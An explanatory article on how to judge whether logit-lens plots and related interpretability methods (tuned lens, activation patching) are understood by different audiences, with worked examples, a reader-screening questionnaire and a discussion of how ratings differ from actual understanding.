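# Judging whether a model explanation is understandable to machine learning engineers, other software engineers and non-engineers

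## What a logit-lens plot shows

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a machine learning model between its input and its output. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this consists of billions of arithmetic operations on long lists of numbers, so researchers condense it into something a person can look at, such as a heatmap, a wiring diagram or a list of words. They make these explanations mostly for one another, but other people might rely on them too, including engineers who train models but do no interpretability work, programmers who only call a model through an interface, and auditors and doctors who do not program. Judging whether one of these readers has understood an explanation is separate from judging whether the explanation is accurate, and it requires first specifying what the reader should understand.

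A logit-lens plot is a grid of ordinary words. It looks like plain English, but readers must know several things it doesn't show before the words mean anything. The method goes back to the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

### From text to a cell in the grid

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, 50,257 for GPT-2, and different models split words differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This example comes from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing model internals to people outside the field.

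The model replaces each token with a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2) and passes the list through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. A layer does not start the list afresh. It computes an adjustment and adds it on, so the state after layer $l$ is the previous state plus whatever the layer contributed:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1})$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Layers also use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier positions to later ones, but not the other way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, states that the residual stream at the first layer encodes little beyond the identity of the token at that position. At the last layer, the model computes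 its prediction of the next token directly from the stream.

To turn the state into a prediction, the model uses the unembedding, a large table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the state by a token's row gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Normally the model takes this step once per position, after the last layer. The logit lens takes it early. For the state $h_l$ at layer $l$ it computes

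$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

where LN is the model's own final normalisation, which rescales the state to a standard size, $W_U$ is the unembedding, and $p_l$ is the resulting list of probabilities. Every part of the formula comes from the model itself, and none of it needs training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the shortcut's assumption explicit: it gives the output the model would have if every remaining layer contributed zero.

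A made-up model has a vocabulary of four tokens and states of four numbers. At some layer and position, its state is (6, 2, 6, 2). The logit lens normalises this state by subtracting the average, 4, and dividing by the standard deviation, 2, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1). (Real models add a learned scaling, and some skip the subtraction.) It then multiplies the normalised numbers by the matching numbers in each token's row of the unembedding and adds up the products for that token. For "Rome", whose row is (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0), the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.

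| Token | Row in the unembedding | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (1, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 |
| Italy | (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| the | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Paris | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Softmax divides each entry in the fourth column by the column's total, 11.48. The cell in the plot would show "Rome", shaded for its probability of 0.64, but not "Italy", which has a probability of 0.24. Softmax would have produced a most likely token from any four numbers, meaningful or not, because the probabilities it assigns to the available tokens always sum to 1. So a word in a cell is not, by itself, evidence that the state held anything like a word.

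### Reading the plot

A full plot repeats this calculation for every layer and every token position. nostalgebraist put the layers on the vertical axis and the input tokens along the bottom, printed the top token in each cell and coloured the cell by its score. Lincroft and colleagues instead use a row for each position and a column for each layer. Shading varies too, so readers need to check the legend. In the GPT-2 plots in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025), a darker cell means a higher probability in one colour scheme but a lower probability in two others.

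This example uses a readout at the last position, above "of", for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The numbers are invented.

| Layer | Top-ranked token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | the | 0.04 |
| 20 | Italy | 0.22 |
| 30 | Rome | 0.61 |
| Output | Rome | 0.93 |

A careful expert might describe it like this: "If we decode the state after layer 10 with the model's own output step, the top token is 'the', but at only 4 percent, so no token is strongly favoured. After layer 20 the top token is 'Italy', at 22 percent. The other 78 percent is spread over tokens this table doesn't list, and 'Rome' may well be second. After layer 30 'Rome' is top with 61 percent, and in the model's actual output it has 93 percent. So 'Rome' overtook 'Italy' somewhere between layers 20 and 30. I can't tell from this whether 'Italy' was a necessary step towards 'Rome', or whether the answer was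 already present at layer 10 in some form the output step doesn't decode."

The four rows fit two explanations equally well: the model may first identify the country and then narrow it down to the city, or "Italy" may be a by-product that no later layer uses. The expert's reading therefore doesn't claim that the first explanation is true. The expert also reads 0.93 only as the probability that the next token is "Rome", because a model can assign the same probability to a false continuation.

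The table covers one position, but a full plot has predictions above every token of the prompt. The model was trained to predict the next token at each position, and it applies the same unembedding at all of them. The cells above a token therefore show predictions of the token that follows it. Above "city", for example, a good final guess is "of". Newcomers often find this odd, since a chatbot seems to answer only once the question is complete. When the model generates text, the software around it uses only the prediction at the last position, appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

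A cell in the middle of a prompt can also be informative when it shows a word that nobody would expect to come next. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Lincroft and colleagues decoded layer 40 at "um", the final piece of "Colosseum". The top ten tokens there included "Rome" but not the token that the model finally predicted to follow "um". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, offers an explanation using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about the man, including basketball and Chicago, before it needs either.

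Only the last position completes the prompt, and it adds just one token, so for the plot to be readable, the continuation should be a single token that is much more likely than the alternatives. Lincroft and colleagues list what goes wrong with other prompts. A prompt that stops at the end of a sentence yields punctuation, an answer of several tokens yields a fragment of a word, and a stray space at the end changes which token comes out.

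The number of tokens (word pieces) in an answer also affects the layer at which it appears. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a refined version of the lens to follow correct answers to factual prompts through the layers of several open models. One-token answers emerged around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and around layer 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer emerged at about layer 25 in both. Readers comparing two plots should therefore check the number of tokens in each answer before concluding that one fact was harder for the model to recall.

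### What the readout leaves out

The expert is cautious about "Italy" because the logit lens shows only what the output step can decode from a state, not what the later layers do with that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes the method as correlational for this reason. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear because later layers overwrite it, and information that the later layers depend on may never reach the top of any list.

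*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) measured how often a model can be steered to do a task when the logit lens rarely shows the answer. The study covered 12 simple tasks, such as naming a word's opposite or a country's capital, on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf computed a vector from worked examples, added it to the model's state on prompts without examples, and checked whether the model then did the task. Nadaf also ran the models without the vector and searched every layer for the right answer among the logit lens's top ten tokens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the lens showed the answer in no more than a tenth of cases at its best layer. In 3 combinations, the lens showed the answer but the vector did not work.

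This does not prove that the answer was already hidden in the state. The added vector may act as an instruction that later layers carry out, which is how Nadaf interprets it. A follow-up gives stronger evidence. A small neural network trained to recover the answer from the model's states succeeded in five of the ten cases, so in those cases the information was present but the lens did not show it. Kongmanee likewise states that a poor lens result at a layer does not mean that the answer cannot be decoded there.

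Early layers pose a separate problem, because the unembedding is suited to states in the last layer's format and early states often have a different one. nostalgebraist found that GPT-2's first layers decoded to odd tokens such as "Garland". Belrose and colleagues found worse results in other models. The logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token.

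Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens consistently favours some words over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits. With a bias that large, a change in the top token from one layer to the next may reflect the lens as much as the model. Belrose and colleagues warn against reading the sequence of top tokens as a belief gradually updated by evidence.

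Middle layers can also mislead. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that when models labelled news items with the letter A or B, the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than either letter. Compared with real readouts like these, the invented Colosseum readout is rather too tidy, because a real layer 10 would be at least as likely to show a fragment of a word as "the".

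### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair. Their tuned lens passes the state through a learned correction before the unembedding, with a separate correction for each layer:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big)$$

Here $A_l$ is a matrix and $b_l$ is a constant list of numbers. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* documentation explains that the correction compensates for ways representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, without changing the model itself.

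The corrected readouts were much less biased, predicted text better, and gave sensible words in layers where the logit lens had failed. But someone must fit the correction for every layer of every model. The original recipe took 250 training steps of about 260,000 tokens each, though a lens fitted to a base model carried over well to a fine-tuned version of it. Lincroft and colleagues kept the plain logit lens in their tool, partly to avoid this work and partly because a fitted lens adds a step that the model does not perform, which they would have to explain to readers in the interface.

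Later work found a subtler drawback: a correction trained to match the final output learns to predict that output early. Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. In one of these, the model had to reach "red" by way of "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, with fragments such as "vah" in lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward and pushed "Mars" into the lower ranks. They also found that almost all of the tuned lens's advantage in the earliest layers came from the constant $b_l$. That constant is the same for every prompt, so the lens's output in those layers was in effect independent of the input.

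Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to argue that models start with a statistical guess. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80 percent of those common-word guesses. To test whether the lens itself had produced the pattern, they retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still appeared constantly in early layers. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from the weight of "the" in the lens's training. But the test doesn't obviously rule out that the lens defaults to common words when it can't decode anything from the state. The finding about $b_l$ suggests it might, although that finding comes from a different model. It is still unclear whether an early "the" in a tuned-lens plot comes from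 the model or the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues built another variant, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to a state alters the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses that estimate as the correction. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), it recovers the tokens a model is poised to put into words, and does so at earlier layers than the logit lens. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it recovered known intermediate steps more reliably than the others on all six sets of test prompts. Its readouts in roughly the first third of the model were still mostly noise. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but predicts many false positives in practice. A plot's caption needs to name the lens because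 two lenses can give different words for the same state, as with "Mars" and "red", even when both work as designed.

### Activation patching

Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it uses. In activation patching, they copy one state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. This takes three runs. The first uses a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for which the model outputs "Paris". The second uses a target prompt that differs as little as possible, "The Colosseum is in the city of", for which it outputs "Rome". The third repeats the target prompt, but the experimenter replaces the state at one layer and one position with the corresponding state from the source run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

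Lincroft and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They took the layer-20 state at "Tower", where the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, and used it to replace the layer-20 state at "um" in the Colosseum prompt. The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so replacing that one state was enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. The experiment does not show whether other states also hold the information, or whether the same layer and position matter for other prompts. To find out, researchers repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. If the output had stayed "Rome", the likely conclusion would have been that the relevant information was elsewhere.

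Lincroft and colleagues go further and claim that such a patch shows that the output depends on the tokens the user read in the cell. This seems too strong. The patch changes thousands of numbers at once, including those that encode "France" and "Paris" and everything the lens did not decode, and any of them may have caused the change in output. A swap test by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to testing the claim. They exchanged only the components of the state that correspond to two tokens and checked whether the output changed to the answer the new token implies. For the invented readout, patching the layer-20 state at "of" would test whether that state matters. To test "Italy" itself, one would exchange its component for that of "France" and see whether the model outputs "Paris".

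Patching can also check a lens's results independently. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which a model stops gathering the permitted answers to a multiple-choice question and starts choosing among them. They then took states from a different task, in which the permitted answers were "positive" and "negative", and patched them into questions with the options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". That depth matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models, but not in Llama3-8B.

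### What a reader has to grasp

A reader who has understood a logit-lens plot knows these facts and can apply them to a plot they have not seen before:

1. Each cell belongs to one layer and one token position, and the word in it is a guess at the token that comes next.
2. The model computes a prediction at every position of the prompt, and the one at the last position continues the text.
3. The word in a cell is only the top of a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Its probability may be small, and close rivals are invisible.
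4. The probability concerns the next token. It is not the chance that the resulting sentence is true.
5. Words at intermediate layers come from applying the model's output step early. The model does not output them, and later layers often replace them.
6. A nonsensical word at an early layer usually means that the output step cannot decode the state. It does not mean that the model is confused.
7. A word that appears in the plot can be decoded from the state at that point, which leaves open whether the model uses it.
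8. A word that is missing from the plot may still be present in the state in a form the lens does not decode.
9. Showing that the model uses a state takes an intervention such as activation patching, and a single patch supports a claim about one layer and position in one pair of prompts.
10. A plot describes one prompt in one model, so a general claim needs many prompts.

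## Which differences between readers matter

Most readers already know something that helps them read a logit-lens plot. Someone who has trained a transformer knows that the model predicts at every position, and a statistician knows that the top entry in a ranking can have a small share of the total. The word "expert" covers at least four things, and a reader can have one without the others, but people who write explanations often divide readers only into experts and lay readers.

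The less readers know about how models work, the more they must learn from the explanation. Readers also differ in their fluency with plots, meaning whether they habitually find the axes, check the legend and notice which colours represent higher values. Knowledge of the prompt's subject also matters, but it is easy to overlook because almost everyone can see that "Italy" is related to "Rome". If the prompt is about a drug interaction and the top token at layer 20 is "blood", a pharmacist can tell whether that fits the mechanism, but most engineers can't.

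The last of the four differences is the decision the reader has to make, which isn't a skill. An engineer who wrongly concludes that the model reaches "Rome" by way of "Italy" may waste an afternoon on patches. An auditor who makes the same mistake may put it in a formal finding, so it matters more that the auditor knows the model doesn't necessarily use a word just because it can be decoded.

### Separating what people know from what they need

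*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) argues that any explanation raises the question "explainable to whom?" The usual answer is a list of roles. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) divides users into data scientists, data analysts and domain experts. It says that data engineers read performance metrics and plots easily but lack the context behind operational decisions, while domain experts have the context but little familiarity with the statistics. That is probably true of many teams, but the division assumes that knowledge of models, fluency with plots and the decision at hand vary together.

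Suresh, Gomez and colleagues had already objected to divisions of this kind in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021). A category such as "model consumer" includes both the doctor and the patient, who have very different medical knowledge. An auditor may want the same level of detail as a developer but lack the developer's training. A single scale from novice to expert also falls short because it leaves out what people learn from practice and experience.

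Their alternative describes a person's knowledge by its type and by the context in which it applies. Formal knowledge comes from textbooks and long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. The context may be machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting, which they call the milieu. For instance, the mathematics of a model's architecture is formal knowledge of machine learning, and a loan applicant's experience of banks is personal knowledge.

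Suresh and colleagues describe needs separately, at three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging a model, complying with regulations, justifying an action to someone else and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a person might look for discriminatory behaviour to contest a decision or to decide how far to rely on the model.

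They checked the scheme by applying it to 58 papers on interpretability and its users, with at least two of the team coding each paper. Every category appeared in more than one paper, but some were much more common than others. Twenty-three papers described people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and only four described people with formal knowledge of the social setting. Debugging and justifying decisions each appeared in 21 papers, and contesting a decision appeared in seven. A few needs, such as persuading the user, did not fit the scheme. The vocabulary therefore covers most of what researchers had written about, but because nobody measured understanding, the exercise does not show that people in different categories understand explanations differently.

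The scheme covers three of the four components. Knowledge of models belongs to the machine learning context, knowledge of the prompt's subject to the data context, and the decision to the objectives. The fourth, fluency with plots, has no obvious place because people can learn it from machine learning, statistics or weather maps. It still deserves separate treatment, because a single question can test for it and a better legend may help readers who lack it.

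### Three audiences

Dividing readers into three audiences is a workable start for explanations of model internals. The division is based on what readers know about models and what they typically have to decide.

| Audience | Knowledge of models | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineers | Train, adapt or evaluate models and know roughly how a transformer works, but not necessarily interpretability research | What to change or test next in a model |
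| Software engineers outside machine learning | Program professionally and may call models through an interface, but have not studied their internals | Whether to build on a model, and what checks to put around it |
| Non-engineers | Have no professional background in programming or machine learning, but may be experts in another field | Whether to accept, question or act on an output or a claim about a model |

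Job titles don't reliably show which group a reader belongs to. A "machine learning engineer" whose job is connecting a chatbot to a company database belongs in the second row, and a biologist who fine-tunes language models belongs in the first. Readers within every row also differ in how easily they read plots and how much they know about the subject, and some readers only partly fit their row.

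Many machine learning engineers have probably never come across the residual stream. In the user study for *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring concepts inside language models, all 12 participants were computer science students with experience of language model research, but only three had worked on explainability. Most did understand the basics of the technique behind the tool. Engineers who don't know the residual stream still belong in the first row. They already know about layers, vocabularies and softmax, so a paragraph on how layers add to a running total should be enough.

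A statistician who reads heatmaps daily but knows little about language models belongs with the non-engineers, but doesn't need the legend explained. Familiarity with heatmaps may also mislead them. In most heatmaps, every cell measures the same quantity, so a darker cell means more of it. In a logit-lens plot, the quantity changes with the word. For example, 0.22 at layer 20 is the probability of "Italy", and 0.61 at layer 30 is the probability of "Rome". The statistician may mistake these for a single probability rising from 0.22 to 0.61. This is an inference from how the plot works, not an observed error.

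The third awkward case is a linguist who spots a pattern that engineers miss. Lincroft and colleagues saw something close to this when they gave the logit lens to thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research. One student used a "roses are red" prompt and noticed near-rhymes such as "aroo" in the middle layers before the model produced its rhyme. Another wrote a list that paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", then left "pilot" without a partner. Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer produced "co", presumably the start of "copilot". An engineer checking only whether the model gets the right answer could miss both patterns.

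The student who found "steward" did not know how to draw a conclusion about the model's general behaviour from it. Subject knowledge helped the student find a pattern worth testing, but not design the test. The linguist therefore needs the same help with evidence as other non-engineers, but an engineer could benefit from asking the linguist which words to look for.

### What an AI background changes

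The best direct comparison of readers with and without a background in AI concerns robots rather than language models. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates from an AI course at a US university with 83 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, the students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on a knowledge test and report at least some knowledge of AI. The online workers had to report that they knew nothing about AI or programming and had taken no AI classes.

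Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed only numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of the future reward from each action, but participants did not know what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. They then ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and their willingness to give it a second chance after a failure.

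Both the AI students and the online workers liked the robot that gave reasons. Across all participants, its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that only announced its moves, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the robot that gave numbers. The groups differed on the other two robots. The odds of a higher ranking for the robot that gave numbers were about 2.15 times as high among the AI students as among the online workers, while the odds for the robot that only announced its moves were about twice as high among the online workers.

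The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but judged the robot with numbers more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to debug the robot, although Q-values don't show why one action is better than another. Some online workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, but for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

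These rankings reflect impressions, and nobody tested whether participants could predict or explain what the robots did. The groups had similar ages and levels of education but may have differed in other ways, since experimenters can't randomly assign people an AI background. The screening also largely excluded software engineers outside machine learning, because programmers who have never studied AI don't qualify for the AI group but know too much about computing for the other one.

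Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that readers who know more about AI are more careful. The students knew more and were also more impressed by the numbers. The probabilities in a logit-lens plot could have a similar effect on machine learning engineers, who are used to debugging with such numbers.

### The case against sorting readers

Differences between readers may matter less than designers assume. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues tested this in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) with 149 people aged 18 to 67, recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each spent up to 20 minutes reviewing online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, the interface highlighted the ten words that contributed most to the label, according to a method called LIME, and showed their weights in a bar chart.

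Nimmo and colleagues then looked for links between participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits and their engagement with the explanations, their trust, how well they thought they understood the system, and how well they actually understood it. A 12-question test, scored out of 15, measured actual understanding. The only robust result was that older participants and those who scored higher on the personality trait of openness did slightly worse on this test.

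The effects were small. Each additional year of age was associated with an average score 0.065 points lower, or about 1.3 points lower for a twenty-year age difference. Age and all five personality traits together accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues suspect that the result for openness is a measurement error, because their short personality questionnaire measures that trait less reliably. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different and question whether tailoring explanations to individuals is worth the effort.

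This result gives little evidence about how AI experience affects people's understanding of explanations of model internals. Participants rated their own experience from 0 to 10. About 95 percent chose a number between 1 and 4, and no one went above 6. The sample had too few experienced people to show whether machine learning engineers read explanations differently from everyone else. The material was also much easier than a logit-lens plot. A reader can see why an insult would count towards "toxic" without knowing what a layer is, and the researchers chose the comments because they required no specialist knowledge. They suggest that skill at reading graphs might matter, but they did not measure it.

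Nimmo and colleagues still recommend studying larger groups with more marked differences, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators, before tailoring explanations more finely. Their result is a good reason not to write separate versions of an explanation for older readers or for introverts. It also means that any other division of readers, including the one into three audiences, needs evidence to justify it. Researchers could test that division directly by giving all three audiences the same logit-lens plot and questions, measuring the four components separately and checking which of them predicted the scores.

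### A screening questionnaire

Asking readers to rate their own expertise is the easiest way to sort them, but the ratings may measure confidence rather than expertise. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020), participants tried systems that build machine learning models automatically, rated their own expertise in data science and took numeracy tests. Among the 38 who completed everything, self-rated expertise correlated with self-rated numeracy but not with the test results. The sample is small, but Nimmo and colleagues found something similar with explanations. How well their participants thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (0.014) with how well they actually understood it.

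Gleaves and colleagues also found that understanding a system's output and explaining how the system produced it were separate abilities in participants' ratings, with a correlation of only 0.33. A questionnaire should therefore use separate questions to test knowledge of plots and knowledge of models. It should also ask people what they have done rather than how good they are at it.

| Question | Answer to look for | What it settles |
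|---|---|---|
| 1. Have you trained, adapted or evaluated a machine learning model yourself? | Yes or no | Audience |
| 2. Do you regularly write or review code at work? | Yes or no | Audience |
| 3. A language model reads a prompt of ten tokens. At how many positions does it predict the next token? (1, 10, it varies, don't know) | 10 | Audience |
| 4. What does a transformer layer do with the state it receives? (Replaces it, adds to it, looks it up in a list of answers, don't know) | Adds to it | Whether to explain the residual stream |
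| 5. Which cell in this small heatmap has the highest value? (The legend gives pale colours to high values.) | The palest cell | Whether to explain the axes and colours |
| 6. Which of these words are connected with the answer to the prompt? (For the Colosseum: Italy, Tiber, Seine) | Italy and Tiber | Whether to add notes on the subject |
| 7. What will you do or decide after reading the explanation? | Open | Which claims and limits to put first |

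A reader who says yes to question 1 and answers question 3 correctly counts as a machine learning engineer. Anyone else who says yes to question 2 counts as a software engineer outside machine learning, and the remaining readers count as non-engineers. Someone who evaluates models for a living but thinks a model predicts only once per prompt therefore gets an explanation for software engineers, or for non-engineers if they don't write code.

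The answers to questions 4 to 7 show what to add or leave out for a particular reader, but they don't change which audience that reader belongs to. Question 7 may matter most, because a non-engineer who is curious why chatbots get facts wrong and one who has to sign an audit report can answer the first six questions identically and still need different explanations.

The proposed questions and sorting rule still need to be tested. Ehsan and colleagues set the cut-offs for their screening test through repeated pilots and advice from the course's teachers, and a team could do the same here with a few readers of each kind. Readers should answer the questions before they see the explanation, because a good explanation reveals the answers to questions 3 and 4.

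## Understanding is not satisfaction, trust or faithfulness

When readers rate how clear a logit-lens plot was, their average score measures satisfaction. Such ratings are easy to collect, but people often use them instead as evidence that readers understood the plot. Understanding, satisfaction, trust and faithfulness need separate definitions because each calls for a different kind of evidence.

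| Notion | Definition | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A reader can read the explanation correctly, use it on new cases and say what it does not show | Ask questions that have right answers |
| Satisfaction | How clear, useful or complete a reader says the explanation is | Ask for a rating |
| Trust | How willing a reader is to rely on the model, or on the explanation | Ask for a rating, or watch whether the reader follows the model's answers |
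| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation describes what the model computes, whoever reads it | Run experiments on the model, without any readers |

### One readout, four notions

The Colosseum prompt takes up ten tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, so a full logit-lens heatmap for it has 800 cells. If someone printed the heatmap without axis labels or a legend, in type too small to read, every cell could still be accurate, but nobody could understand the heatmap well enough to answer a question about the model.

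The opposite failure is a sentence like "At layer 20 the model is thinking about Italy." Anyone can read it, and many would probably rate it very clear. But the invented readout shows only that "Italy" is the top token at layer 20, at just 22 percent, and nothing shows that later layers use it. A swap test might show that the sentence is partly right. Without one, a reader who can repeat the sentence word for word has learned something the plot doesn't show.

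Trust can change separately from the other three. The readout covers one prompt, so it gives no reason to expect a right answer about the Alhambra. A reader might still see "Italy" replaced by "Rome", find the order sensible and decide that the model is reliable about monuments. An expert who reads the same four rows correctly may trust the model no more than before.

### The argument from ratings

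When a team calls an explanation understandable because users said so, its argument has this form:

1. Readers rate the explanation clear.
2. Readers who rate an explanation clear have understood it.
3. So readers have understood the explanation, and it is understandable.

A survey can show that readers rated an explanation as clear. Concluding that they understood it depends on a premise that usually goes unstated, which is that people understand the explanations they rate as clear. If that is true, people who give higher ratings should do better on questions with right answers, and a change that helps people answer those questions should also raise the ratings.

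In Nimmo and colleagues' study of toxic comments, people's sense of their own understanding was almost unrelated to their test scores, which is evidence against the first of these predictions. Many other studies can't test either prediction because they collect only ratings.

### Who gives high ratings

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers plain-English questions about the parts of a neural network, such as what one dimension encodes. The researchers tried it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (a CNN) and on one that generates faces (a VAE). Evaluators with three levels of expertise rated the answers on seven five-point scales, 612 times in all. The main text reports 15 evaluators, but the reliability tables list nine.

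| Scale | CNN: beginners | CNN: intermediates | CNN: experts | VAE: beginners | VAE: intermediates | VAE: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.48 | 4.05 | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.19 | 3.75 |
| Faithfulness | 4.33 | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 3.99 | 3.72 | 4.29 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| Usefulness | 4.31 | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 4.07 | 3.50 |
| Specificity | 4.42 | 4.08 | 3.88 | 4.23 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
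| Trustworthiness | 4.43 | 3.87 | 3.60 | 4.16 | 3.98 | 3.55 |
| Coherence | 4.39 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.38 | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Overall | 4.40 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.17 | 4.11 | 3.76 |

The beginners' ratings suggest that they understood the answers best, but nobody tested whether they did. Their average ratings for the CNN all lie between 4.31 and 4.48, which looks more like one general impression than seven separate judgements. They rated faithfulness 4.33, although nobody can tell from an answer alone whether it matches what the network computes.

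The evaluators also barely agreed on which answers were good. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in single ratings comes from the answers themselves, was 0.060 for the CNN and 0.066 for the VAE. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, was −0.009 for the CNN and 0.021 for the VAE.

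Chouman and colleagues argue that these coefficients are low because the experts applied stricter standards and marked everything lower, not because evaluators disagreed at random. They add that any two evaluators came within one point of each other in 76 to 78 percent of cases. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most scores were high. Two people who ignored the answers and scored at random, giving a 5 in 35 percent of cases, a 4 in 38 percent, a 3 in 20 percent and a 2 in 7 percent, would average 4.01, about the same as the real average. They would still come within one point of each other 76 percent of the time. With scores spread like that, the differences between the three levels of expertise would account for less than a tenth of the variation, which seems too little to explain such low agreement.

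The gap between beginners and experts could also come from personal habit, since some people give fives much more freely than others, and nine evaluators are too few to separate habit from expertise. If the nine divided evenly, each level had three people, and a single expert who habitually marked about 1.2 points lower than everyone else would have produced the whole gap of 0.41 on the VAE. The gap on the CNN is larger, but it doesn't rule out habit if the same nine people rated both networks, as the matching labels in the tables suggest.

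The experts may well have had stricter standards. If so, a low rating still would not show poor understanding, because a reader who understood the answer very well could rate it low for not giving them more.

Two language models, Claude-Opus and GPT-5.1, rated the same systems. Claude-Opus's overall scores were above the human average by 0.59 points on the VAE and 0.47 on the CNN, and GPT-5.1's were above it by 0.24 and 0.22. For comprehensibility on the VAE, GPT-5.1 gave 4.77, while the human beginners gave 4.08. A model's comprehensibility rating is an estimate of how easy people find an answer to follow, and here the estimate was too high.

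A study with different participants found a pattern similar to the human ratings. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave ten novices and ten machine learning experts a tool that builds models without programming and explains them with three kinds of chart. The novices were more satisfied with the explanations, though the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082). They also reported more trust in the system, but the items on the trust questionnaire were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.60, and the usual minimum is 0.70). The experts complained more about missing detail, which is consistent with their having stricter standards. At least 80 percent of participants completed each task with the explanations, but the paper doesn't report completion separately for novices and experts, so it doesn't show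 which group understood the explanations better.

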